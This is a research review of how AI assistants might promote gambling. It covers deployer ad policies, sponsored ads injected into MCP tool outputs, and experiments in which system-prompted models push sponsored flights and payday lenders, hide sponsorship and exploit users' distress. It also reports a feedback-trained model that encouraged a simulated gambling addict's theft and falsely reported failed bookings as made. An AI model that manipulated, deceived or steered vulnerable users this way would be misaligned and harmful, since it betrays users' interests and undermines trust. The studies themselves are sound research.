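Android Authority's *Gemini's clean chat interface may not stay ad-free for long* (2026) reports that Philipp Schindler, a Google executive, said in April that advert formats from AI Mode could carry over to Google's Gemini app. If that happens, users would depend on Google to carry over the gambling exclusion too.

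### Microsoft, Meta, xAI, Perplexity and Anthropic

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compares the official positions of several deployers as of May 2026. It covers formats and targeting but not lists of banned products, so it does not establish whether Microsoft accepts betting adverts in its Copilot assistant. Microsoft places adverts below Copilot's reply and adds a short passage, which it calls an "ad voice", to explain how the advert relates to the chat. Microsoft chooses adverts based on the whole session, so if it accepted betting adverts, a user who mentioned losing a bet could see one after a later question about something else.

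Meta had disclosed no paid placement inside Meta AI, but it says it may use people's conversations with the assistant to personalise adverts across its platforms. A chat about football odds could in principle change which adverts someone sees on Instagram the next day, even if the assistant itself showed none. The user might never connect those adverts with the chat.

Qiu and Mei found no official documentation of adverts in Grok, xAI's assistant. Grok is built into the social network X, whose *Gambling content* policy allows adverts for sports betting, online casinos and gambling affiliates in the United States, with restrictions. American affiliates cannot link directly to a betting site or let people place a bet on the page the advert links to. X accepts licensed betting companies and authorised affiliates in Britain, rejects affiliates in Spain, and accepts only state-run lotteries in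 Italy. The policy covers X's own advertising products and does not mention Grok, so it does not show that betting companies can buy a place in Grok's answers. However, X already has gambling advertisers and a process for approving them, which would make it easier to offer them places in Grok's answers.

Perplexity, an AI search company, lets American users buy products through its assistant. It says an algorithm ranks the products and advertisers cannot pay to appear among them. Anthropic promises the most: no sponsored links beside conversations with Claude, no advertiser influence on Claude's answers, and no third-party product placements that the user did not ask for. Claude can presumably still name a betting site when a user asks for one. The promise does not cover other companies' assistants that run on Anthropic's models.

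### Prediction-market odds and purchases in the chat

In July 2026 OpenAI began showing Kalshi's odds for World Cup matches in ChatGPT's search results. The Next Web's *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* (2026) describes this as OpenAI's first deal with a regulated betting exchange. OpenAI has not said whether either company paid the other or whether they share revenue.

DeFi Rate's *OpenAI Begins Showing Kalshi World Cup Odds in ChatGPT Search Results* (2026) tested the feature. A search for the semi-final between France and Spain produced a card that gave France a 59 per cent chance of advancing, with an unclickable label, "Source: Kalshi". Odds appeared for specific upcoming matches but not for a general search such as "World Cup winner", or for American baseball or football games. DeFi Rate publishes promotional codes for Kalshi and Polymarket, so it has some commercial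 interest in the subject, but anyone could have repeated its searches at the time.

OpenAI's help page describes the odds as information and adds, "You cannot place bets through ChatGPT, per our Usage Policies." This wording suggests that OpenAI considers buying a Kalshi contract a bet, so its advertising ban would cover these contracts.

Showing the odds gave Kalshi a place within the search result, closer to the answer than any advertiser can get in ChatGPT, and in front of people who may never have heard of it. OpenAI's ban on gambling adverts did not prevent this, because the odds were not an advert. OpenAI did leave out Kalshi's logo and any link to its site, and there is a reasonable case for showing the odds, since a football fan with no interest in betting may want a forecast. Google has also added data from Kalshi and Polymarket to its search results and to Google Finance.

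Purchases in the chat are a more remote concern. Google has introduced a checkout in AI Mode and the Gemini app, starting with Etsy and Wayfair, and named Shopify, Target and Walmart as the next partners. These companies all sell ordinary goods or help others sell them. A commission on such goods gives a deployer no reason to encourage betting, though a similar system could take casino deposits if a deployer allowed it.

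### Adverts inside the tools that assistants use

An assistant can also pick up adverts from outside software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for AI models to call tools such as a hotel search, and the model reads the text a tool returns before writing its reply. If the tool's maker has put a paid listing at the top of that text, the model can repeat the listing without the label that marks it as paid. The deployer may earn nothing from the listing and may not know it is there.

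Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is in *Ads for Agents*. In November they examined 101,363 publicly accessible MCP servers, the programs that provide these tools, and found evidence of adverts on 579, or 0.57 per cent. When they sent test queries, 226 servers returned adverts, and on about half of those the tool's maker had inserted them. Only 9.3 per cent of the 6,499 adverts they checked were explicitly labelled as sponsored, and 65 per cent of the links hid their destination.

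Adding an intention to buy to a query also often changed the adverts substantially, while repeating the original query brought back nearly the same ones. The labelling stayed the same. A tool that worked this way could show different gambling offers to someone who asks how betting odds work and someone who is ready to bet.

Pouryousef and colleagues list 173 advertising networks aimed at AI agents. One is called "Rollhub / Agent Casino affiliate", so at least one business appears to be offering casino referrals this way. The study does not report how many of the adverts were for gambling, and it leaves out servers that require a login. Adverts in tools are rare among public servers, but the study does not measure how often people use the tools or whether the adverts reach them, so nobody yet knows how many people the adverts lead to a casino.

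### Whether betting companies pay general assistants

No known public record shows a betting company paying OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI, Perplexity or Anthropic to promote gambling in an assistant's answers. The Kalshi arrangement comes closest, but it displays odds without urging anyone to bet, and its terms are secret. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no large assistant whose deployer openly auctioned places in the generated text. OpenAI says ChatGPT's answers stay independent of its adverts.

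This is only weak evidence that no such payments exist, since a private contract need not appear in any public document. A published policy is good evidence of what a company has promised and what an advertiser can apply to buy, and it lets users and regulators hold the company to its promises. But it doesn't show whether the filters work, how the model answers a question about betting, or which targets the company sets for its staff and its training. OpenAI reported early in its advertising trial that adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. Those results cover users' reactions to adverts in general, and would not show whether an answer had encouraged someone to gamble.

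### Betting companies' own assistants

The commercial interest is much clearer when a betting company runs the assistant. *Sports Betting Goes Agentic*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes AceAI, a chatbot in the app of the American betting company FanDuel. AceAI helps customers build bets that win only if more than one thing happens, such as Argentina winning and Lionel Messi scoring.

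Combined bets can cost customers much more than single ones. If a company keeps an average of 5 per cent of the stake on each of four unrelated bets, a customer who combines them gets back 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81.5 per cent of the stake, on average, and the company keeps about 18.5 per cent. Events in the same match affect each other, so the company has to price them together and its share may differ. A betting company still has a clear reason to offer an assistant that makes combined bets easier to build.

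Other firms charge for betting advice. MonsterGPT, a chatbot that predicts winners and tracks its users' bets, costs $77 a month. Someone who stakes $100 a week would need a profit of almost 18 per cent on their stakes to cover the fee. The firm needs its customers to keep betting, though not to lose. Another company, Sire, sells shares in a pool of bets that its AI agents place automatically through a cryptocurrency wallet, sometimes during a match and faster than a person could.

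It is a matter of public record that these businesses make money by encouraging gambling. FanDuel takes the bets that AceAI helps to build, and betting companies pay Better Collective, which runs Playbook, for the customers it refers. Both assistants are there to sell gambling, so neither company needs a hidden sponsor. OpenAI's and Google's rules for their own adverts do not govern what these assistants recommend.

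## Controlled experiments with sponsored recommendations

Researchers have simulated sponsorship deals to test how assistants treat paying sponsors. In some experiments, they name a sponsor in the system prompt, send the model customer requests and count how often its replies favour the sponsor. In others, participants talk to a chatbot set up to sell something, and the researchers record what the participants choose. The products are mostly flights, loans, books and investment funds.

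### Flights at double the price

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from seven developers as the assistant on a flight-booking site. The system prompt named three sponsoring airlines, picked at random for each trial, and asked the model to favour them. One version of the prompt told the model to "try to guide customers towards purchasing" their flights. A user then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai, and the model had to suggest one of two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other cost $500 to $699.

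Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of user and reasoning setting (whether the model works through the problem in writing before it answers), so chance cannot explain differences this large. They also compared three wordings of the instruction and found no significant difference.

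Wu and colleagues treat the politely worded instruction as a suggestion that a model may decline. But developers train models to follow the system prompt, and a business that asks its assistant to favour partner airlines normally expects it to comply. The test therefore measures how easily an ordinary commercial request overrides the customer's interest. It is not evidence that a model would favour a sponsor without such a request.

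In tests by Wu and colleagues, models recommended the sponsored flight to an average of 64 per cent of users described as surgeons, lawyers or executives, and 49 per cent of those described as fast-food workers, warehouse workers or single parents. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 57 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Reasoning widened the gap, mainly because models that reasoned recommended the more expensive sponsored flight to well-off users more often. The requests may explain part of the gap, since the well-off users were flying to concerts and holidays while the poorer ones were dealing with landlord trouble or a sick relative.

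Wu and colleagues also told the models how much money the user had. When the user could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the more expensive one in 21 per cent of trials. When the user could afford neither, they did so in 32 per cent. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning recommended the more expensive flight to 93 per cent of the poorer users who could afford neither.

### What changes a model's recommendation

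To separate the influences on a model, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000 and the commission from 1 to 20 per cent of the fare. They then fitted a logistic model, a standard way of relating a yes-or-no outcome to several causes:

log-odds of recommending the sponsor = α + β × (c − s)/w + γ × r × s

Here, s is the price of the sponsored flight, c is the price of the cheaper one, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. The log-odds is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model recommends the sponsored flight. The coefficient α is the model's baseline tendency to favour the sponsor, β measures how much the extra cost to the user reduces that tendency, and γ measures how much the commission increases it.

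If the flights cost $1,350 and $600, the extra $750 is three quarters of the wealth of someone with $1,000, but less than half a per cent of the wealth of someone with $200,000. The commission on the more expensive flight is $13.50 at 1 per cent and $270 at 20 per cent. Wu and colleagues divided each term by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies, so that β and γ are comparable. The published values of α appear to be probabilities, which the table gives as percentages.

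| Model, with reasoning | Basic tendency (α) | Cost to user (β) | Commission (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 2.57 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 3 Next | 80% | 0.13 | −0.11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | −0.12 | −0.35 |

If GPT-5.1 starts with a 33 per cent chance of recommending the sponsor, increasing the commission by one standard deviation raises the chance to about 41 per cent. Reducing the relative cost to the user by one standard deviation instead raises it to about 53 per cent. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same reduction in cost raises the chance from 9 to about 56 per cent, and the commission makes almost no difference. Grok 4.1 Fast recommends the sponsor nearly every time, so there is little room for either factor to change the result.

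The payment rule set out earlier, in which a system weighs the user's benefit against the deployer's income, has terms like β and γ but none like α, which matters a great deal in these tests. Once the system prompt names a sponsor, most models favour it to some degree, whether the commission is trivial or large. A generous affiliate contract would therefore have much more effect on whether a deployer writes the sponsor instruction than on how the model applies it.

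Maier and colleagues, in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated this test on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and found the same pattern. It recommended the sponsored flight in 10 to 15 per cent of trials when the user had $500 and in 88 to 93 per cent when the user had $200,000. They also report that their α of 0.81 closely matches the original 0.86, but their figure seems to be a log-odds and the original a probability. A log-odds of 0.81 is a probability of about 69 per cent, so the two results are less close than they report.

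The sensitivity to wealth might protect poorer gamblers less than it protects poorer travellers. A $1,350 fare is plainly too much for someone with $1,000, but a £5 bet looks affordable to almost anyone. The damage comes from the hundreds of bets that may follow it.

### Sponsorship that goes unmentioned

In a second test, the user had already chosen an unsponsored airline and asked to book a flight with it. GPT-5.1 mentioned the sponsored airline in 88 per cent of replies and Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about either flight. But of the replies that mentioned the sponsor, 65 per cent on average did not disclose the sponsorship, and 21 per cent left out the price. The system prompt did not ask for disclosure, and adding a one-line instruction might well have produced it.

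Wu and colleagues' concealment figures are less certain because they used another model, GPT-4o, to judge the replies. Maier and colleagues had three different models judge the same 1,000 replies. The models' estimates of how often a reply mentioned the sponsor were close, ranging from 42 to 47 per cent. Their estimates of how often a reply concealed the sponsorship varied much more, at 33, 34 and 5 per cent.

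*LLMAdBench* (2026), a collection of human judgements about where adverts should go in chatbot replies, found similar problems with AI judges. Even the most consistent of eight models reversed about a quarter of its decisions when the two options appeared in the opposite order. Counts of evasive replies are therefore rough, although counts of replies that name a sponsor are fairly reliable.

### Payday lenders and users in financial trouble

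In a further test, Wu and colleagues gave ten of the models a system prompt that named two sponsors, Advance America and SpeedyCash, with instructions to promote them "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". Both are payday lenders that they class as predatory. A user then described a money problem and asked what to do.

Every model except Claude 4.5 Opus promoted the lenders in at least 60 per cent of its replies. GPT-5.1 did so in 71 per cent, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next reached 100 per cent when they used little or no reasoning. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted them in none of its direct replies and in 1 per cent of those with reasoning.

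The condition in the prompt makes these results more troubling, because a model could have obeyed it fully by never mentioning the lenders. Some models can apply such a condition. In another test, the prompt used the same wording but named study services as the sponsors, and the user asked for help with a maths problem. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini solved the problem and never mentioned a sponsor. Perhaps the difference is that a user who is short of money seems to need a lender, while a user whose maths problem has been solved needs nothing more. A user looking for the best free bet would also seem to need what a betting sponsor sells.

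Whether a payday loan would harm the user depends on the user's situation, which Wu and colleagues picked at random from five. In one, the user cannot afford insulin for a younger brother, and an expensive loan may well be better than no insulin. In three others, the user is short on rent, needs a laptop for school, or has a broken car. In the fifth, the user has just gambled away their life savings. A loan is hardest to defend there, because it gives someone who may be chasing losses more money to bet with and a debt at very high interest.

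Wu and colleagues do not give separate results for the gambler, who should account for about a fifth of the trials. GPT-5.1, which promoted loans in 71 per cent of trials, could therefore have promoted them only to other users. A model that reached 100 per cent must have promoted a payday lender every time the gambler came up, which almost certainly happened many times in 100 trials. So at least two models, in some settings, steered users who had gambled away their savings towards high-cost credit because a sponsor was paying. The results leave open whether the same models would promote gambling to these users.

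The three tests rank the models quite differently. The concealment figures below are averages across settings.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Did not mention the sponsorship | Promoted a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | at least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% | up to 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | at least 60% |

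Claude 4.5 Opus was by far the best of the five models at refusing to promote the payday lenders, though it was the worst at disclosing sponsorship. Gemini 3 Pro was fairly restrained about flights but still promoted payday loans most of the time. A deployer therefore can't rely on a test with flights to learn how its assistant would handle a betting sponsor. Claude's result also shows that a model can follow some commercial instructions and still refuse a harmful one.

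### The replication and the request for a table

Maier and colleagues repeated the payday test on ten models that anyone can download and on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They counted a promotion in 958 of 1,000 replies from the downloadable models and in all 200 replies from the OpenAI models. The lowest rate for any model was 79 per cent.

These figures are probably too high because they come from a keyword search that flagged any reply containing either lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even in a warning. Many sensible answers to a person in debt would include such a warning. The researchers read 30 replies and estimated that the search over-counted by less than 2 per cent. But 30 replies are too few to establish this, since even finding no errors among them would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 10 per cent. The replication supports the original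 finding that promotion is common, but the exact rates deserve little weight.

Maier and colleagues also tested whether users could reduce sponsored recommendations by adding one of four short requests to their message in the flight test. The most effective request was for the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one. With this request, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 per cent to 1.0 per cent across the ten downloadable models, and from 53 per cent to zero for the two OpenAI models.

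The table itself may have had little effect, because the request also told the assistant to pick the cheapest flight, and the sponsored flight was never the cheapest. Another of the four requests, which asked for the cheapest flight on an acceptable schedule without mentioning a table, cut the rate to 2.4 per cent. Telling the assistant to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors cut the rate to 3.7 per cent, while asking it to act as an independent travel adviser left the rate at 20.1 per cent. These results suggest that models follow a clear rule from the user even when the system prompt encourages the opposite.

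Maier and colleagues tried these requests only on flights, so nobody knows whether they would work for payday loans, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Two flights to Mumbai differ mainly in price, and a table makes the better one obvious. A table of payday lenders would show which loan is cheapest, but not whether the user should borrow at all. A neutral table of welcome bonuses would have the same flaw, because it would leave out not betting, which is the best choice for many users. The user also has to think of making the request, and Maier and colleagues argue that a person in financial distress is in no position to shop around. They conclude that safety training is the only control left for harmful products. Claude's result supports the view that such control is possible, although it doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

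### Newer models and users who disclose distress

The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, apart from a few of the downloadable ones. In November 2026, Jiang, Li and colleagues covered some newer models in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, across 12 subject areas, and asked 15 models which option they would recommend. They then told each model, in the system prompt, to get the customer to take the other option. If a model then changes its recommendation, the instruction is almost certainly the cause.

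Across nine downloadable models, the share of replies that pushed the deployer's option rose from 14 per cent without the instruction to 54 per cent with it, and to 69 per cent when the prompt also promised the model points for success. Three recent Gemini models pushed the option in 86 to 91 per cent of replies. Among OpenAI's models, the share fell over time, from 67 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini to 31 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini and at most 2 per cent for GPT-6.1-sol. The study included no Claude or Grok models.

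Jiang and colleagues also measured whether a reply used the customer's troubles as a sales argument. In one example, an airline customer short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommends the refund every time. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cites the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it.

To measure this, the researchers paired each customer who disclosed a difficulty with one who stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." They compared how much the sales goal increased this kind of argument in each group. For example, if the goal raised it from 2 to 20 per cent of replies among anxious customers and from 2 to 13 per cent among calm ones, the targeting effect would be 18 minus 11, or 7 percentage points. The actual effect in the downloadable models was 6.7 points for distress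 and 10.4 points for money trouble. In the newest Gemini model, it was 19.4 and 21.6 points, respectively.

When customers said they were short of money, the most common sales argument was that the cost was a saving or an investment. When they were anxious, it was that the product would bring relief. When they had nobody to talk to, it was often that the assistant was someone they could rely on. All three arguments would suit a betting promotion, although gambling was not among the 12 subject areas.

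These results seem to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that poorer users got better advice about flights, but their study counted recommendations, whereas this one counted arguments that exploit a difficulty. The product also matters, because poverty is an obvious reason not to buy an expensive flight but can sound like a reason to take a quick voucher or a payday loan. It can also sound like a reason to bet, because people who need money may hope to win it. Models need not behave this way, since GPT-5.4-mini's sales goal increased exploitative arguments less among customers short of money than among better-off ones.

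When the system prompt also told the downloadable models to hide the goal and sound neutral, pushing fell to 26 per cent of replies, but the targeting of people with money trouble hardly changed. Hiding the goal also made it much harder to trace to the deployer. Software that Jiang and colleagues had trained on openly promotional replies could still spot exploitative arguments, but on models it had not seen before, it could barely tell better than chance whether the deployer had ordered them.

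Each of these conversations was a single message and a reply, and two other models labelled them. Two human readers checked a sample and mostly agreed with the labels. But every customer was invented, so the study can't show whether a real customer would have taken the voucher.

### Whether people follow the advice

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American ebook readers to choose one book from a catalogue of about 5,500 and told them they would receive it. The software had labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored, without most participants knowing. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked to a chatbot built on one of five models. Afterwards the researchers asked them whether the system had favoured any books, and which. The detection score below is the average share of a participant's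 guesses that were right, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
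| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

About 20 per cent would have picked a sponsored book by chance. Moving from search to a neutral chatbot made no significant difference, so the increase to 61.2 per cent comes from the instruction to persuade. A chatbot that concealed its persuasion was less effective and harder to detect, but it still led many more people to pick sponsored books than neutral placement did.

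The second row is most like ChatGPT's labelled adverts, since the chatbot did no selling. It is some evidence that such adverts influence people much less than a recommendation in the assistant's own words, though the books in that row carried no labels.

All five models were about equally persuasive when promoting novels, including the version of Claude that had refused to promote payday lenders. This is consistent with that refusal, since promoting a novel harms nobody. But it suggests that Claude's restraint depends on how harmful a product looks, and a small bet on a football match might look fairly harmless.

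Salvi and colleagues also examined which tactics the chatbots used to promote sponsored books. The models praised almost every sponsored book, but praise did not predict whether users chose one. Sponsored choices were better predicted by whether the model raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly. The researchers did not control which tactics the models used, so this is only a correlation. If it holds for betting, a biased assistant could be hard to recognise, because it might just sound unenthusiastic when a user considers stopping for the night.

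The participants had little reason to resist the chatbot. The average book cost $7.40, yet when the researchers offered $1 instead, only 30 to 39 per cent kept the book. People who value a book at less than a dollar probably don't care much which one they get. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so participants who followed the chatbot's recommendations were not obviously worse off. After learning about the sponsorship, only about another 5 per cent of participants in the persuasion groups gave up their book for the dollar.

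Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave participants a choice with a right answer. In each period, participants decided how much of 100 units of play money, later convertible to pounds, to put into an index fund. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9 per cent of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3 per cent. If the index does not move, someone who invests 100 units ends with (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2 units in the first fund and (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2 in the second. Index returns scale both amounts equally, so the second fund is better for that investor however the index performs. The first is better for anyone investing 66 units or less.

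Without advice, 64 per cent of participants chose the better fund. The researchers then gave other participants a chatbot instructed to promote one randomly chosen fund. The table shows how many chose the better fund in each case.

| Source of advice | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
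| Another participant, on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, which picked the better fund in 99 per cent of trials when the researchers simply asked it to. The bad advice therefore came from the sales instruction, not from poor arithmetic. The chatbot also helped investors a lot when its instruction matched their interests, so a blanket objection to AI advice would go too far. People in the participants' position rarely know which kind of instruction the chatbot has been given.

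The chatbot was more persuasive than a human amateur on commission. Greubel and colleagues also tested a smaller group of people who said they worked as financial advisers. They were more persuasive than the amateurs but still less persuasive than the chatbot. The stakes were again low, as the wrong fund typically cost an investor 2 or 3 per cent of a few pounds. But this study is closer to gambling than the book study, because it involves money, a hidden cost and a choice most people find hard to work out.

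### Labels and warnings in chat

In the book study, the label and the advance warning together reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Judging by the published margins of error, the true reduction could be anything from nothing to about 12 points, so the result does not prove that labels fail. The labelled and unlabelled groups also took part a few weeks apart. The study does rule out that this label would reduce sponsored choices to anywhere near the 20 per cent expected by chance.

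Disclosure did no better in the fund study. In the version with the bank's chatbot, Greubel and colleagues told investors that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on which fund the investors chose. The results were almost the same as with the neutral chatbot. However, investors did not learn which fund earned the bonus, so they knew the advice might be biased but could not correct for it.

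In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked product mentions into its answers and tested it on 179 people. Some of them saw a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of each reply that contained an advert. About half of those people said they had not noticed the link, and only a handful clicked on it. Participants tended to rate replies with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than replies without adverts. Once they learned about the adverts, many called them manipulative. The comparisons are imprecise because each of the six groups had only around 30 people, and the researchers measured opinions of the chatbot, not purchases.

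Research on flattery has had a similar result. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a test of warnings on chatbots that tend to agree with the user. The more explicit warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far people followed its advice. *LLMAdBench*, which contains more than 18,000 judgements, found that disclosure changes where people prefer an advert to appear in a reply, but it does not measure what they would buy.

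Labels seem to affect what people think of an assistant more than what they do with its advice. Salvi and colleagues suggest this is because a label marks a product as sponsored but does not help the reader see which of the chatbot's arguments are sales talk. A label on a betting recommendation might do even less, since people already know that a betting company wants customers. A notice that the deployer earns 30 per cent of what the user loses would tell the user something new, but none of these experiments tested a disclosure that specific.

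### How far the results apply to gambling

No published experiment appears to have used a betting company as the sponsor. *Queering the Audits* (2026) reports a workshop in which four participants discussed how chatbots with advertising might harm queer users. They gave the example of someone who discloses a gambling problem and then receives casino promotions, but this was a hypothetical concern that had not been tested. The closest evidence is the case in Wu and colleagues' study of a user who had gambled away their savings, where the sponsor was a lender.

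The book and fund studies most resemble the case of a bettor who asks which site to use. Their participants had already agreed to take a book or invest in a fund, and the chatbot influenced only which one they chose. A persuasive assistant would probably send many bettors who ask this to a site that pays for promotion, perhaps even an unlicensed one. The studies are less informative about whether an assistant could persuade someone to bet who had not planned to, or to continue after deciding to stop. People may hold firmer views about gambling than about novels, which would make them harder to persuade, but someone chasing losses may be easier to persuade than any volunteer in a book study. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

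Models may also be more careful with gambling than with other products, since developers could have trained them to be. In that case, the payday loan results would overstate the risk of models promoting gambling. But payday lending is also a well-known danger, and nine of the ten models still promoted it.

Another limit is that Wu and colleagues wrote the system prompts themselves and accessed the models directly, rather than testing ChatGPT or Gemini as the public uses them. The results therefore do not show what OpenAI or Google puts in its own prompts. They apply most directly to the smaller businesses that build on those models. A tipster site could copy the flight prompt, replace the airlines with betting companies and have a working sponsored assistant within an afternoon, unless the model refused or the developer noticed.

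Refusal rates probably depend heavily on which model a site uses. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the deployer's option, while the Gemini models nearly always did. A site that wanted compliance could test several models and keep the one that complied most often, so an average across models may understate the risk from sites that choose a model this way.

Researchers could test gambling promotion directly, and at little cost, by replacing the lenders in Wu and colleagues' payday loan prompt with two betting companies and varying the user from a casual football fan to someone who has just joined a self-exclusion scheme. They would need a run without sponsors for comparison, separate results for each type of user, and human readers to distinguish recommendations from warnings. Testing single messages would still miss part of the problem, because a gambler in trouble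 may return to the same assistant every night for months.

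## Studies of assistants trained or designed to keep users engaged

An assistant that learns from users' approval may learn to encourage their betting, even without a sponsor. Researchers have studied this kind of training in simulations, and OpenAI has described a case where it went wrong in ChatGPT. Most of the other evidence concerns flattery, companion apps and heavy chatbot use. Only one of the studies below trained a model on conversations with gamblers, and those gamblers were simulated.

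### How ratings become training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, as a loop in which the model writes replies to a prompt, the company scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

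Users rate only some replies, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people would prefer. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, explain how Meta does this for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid reviewers compare two replies and choose the more engaging one. The reward model gives each reply a score, r, and its training minimises

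loss = −log σ(r of the chosen reply − r of the rejected reply)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the gap between the scores into a probability. If one reply scores 1 point higher, the reward model predicts that a person would choose it 73 per cent of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the person does choose it and 1.31 if not. The formula records only the choice, so it treats a reply that people chose for its accuracy the same as one they chose for its flattery.

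Reinforcement learning can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a reply that encourages a bet to one that urges caution. The reward model will score the encouraging reply about 0.41 points higher. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the standard theory, training multiplies the odds of the encouraging reply by e to the power of 0.41 divided by the penalty's weight. With a weight of 0.1, a model that originally encouraged 5 per cent of bets would end up encouraging about 75 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a developer could get a similar result without intending to encourage gambling.

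*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) gives a harmless real example. Developers rewarded a model for replies that seemed likely to get a "Love" reaction, which users had often given to messages such as "bye, sending love!" When the developers weighted this reward heavily, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, and the model sometimes repeated the word. A moderate weight raised the share to 2.0 per cent without the repetition.

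### Simulated users who approve of bad habits

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training a model on user approval could make it harmful. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process.

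In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a problem such as drinking, smoking or gambling. In another, they asked whether to try something risky, such as gambling, for the first time. The other two covered political questions and bookings that failed because of a software error.

Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging users' bad habits and telling them that failed bookings had gone through. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards and lottery tickets, was thinking of selling the pharmacy's medicine to buy more of them. The trained model called the plan "clever", explained how to avoid getting caught and said it looked forward to celebrating her winnings.

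This example is the most direct evidence that training on approval can lead a model to encourage gambling. But it is only one example, and the main results combine gambling with other subjects, so they don't show how often the model encouraged it. The simulation also made harmful advice unusually rewarding. The simulated therapy users wanted encouragement, and users who took a risk on the chatbot's advice were designed to have a good experience, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

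In a further test, only some of the therapy users were gullible, and the rest gave good ratings to honest advice. The model could see a short profile of each user that hinted at how gullible they were. Even when just 2 per cent of users were gullible, it learned to encourage their habits while advising everyone else sensibly. When the only hint was the user's favourite colour, the model learned to encourage those who liked red. When the profiles gave no hint, it had to judge from the conversation and made more mistakes, giving harmful replies in 75 per cent of conversations with gullible users and 20 per cent of those with others.

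Even if few users are gullible, a model that can identify them can raise its ratings by flattering them, without losing ratings from the majority. Suppose encouragement raises a gullible user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. Encouragement then raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gullible. If 2 per cent of users are gullible and the model can't tell which, it gets the highest ratings by urging caution on everyone. But if a message contains a clue that is 100 times as common among gullible users as among others, the chance that its writer is gullible rises to about 67 per cent, and encouragement raises the expected rating. A bettor who writes about a winning system and a run of near misses might be giving such a clue.

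Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped more, but in the booking setting the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying about the error. Training hardly changed the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and when 2 per cent of users were gullible, the scores did not differ from the original model's. A test that averages over ordinary users could therefore miss an assistant that encourages only vulnerable gamblers.

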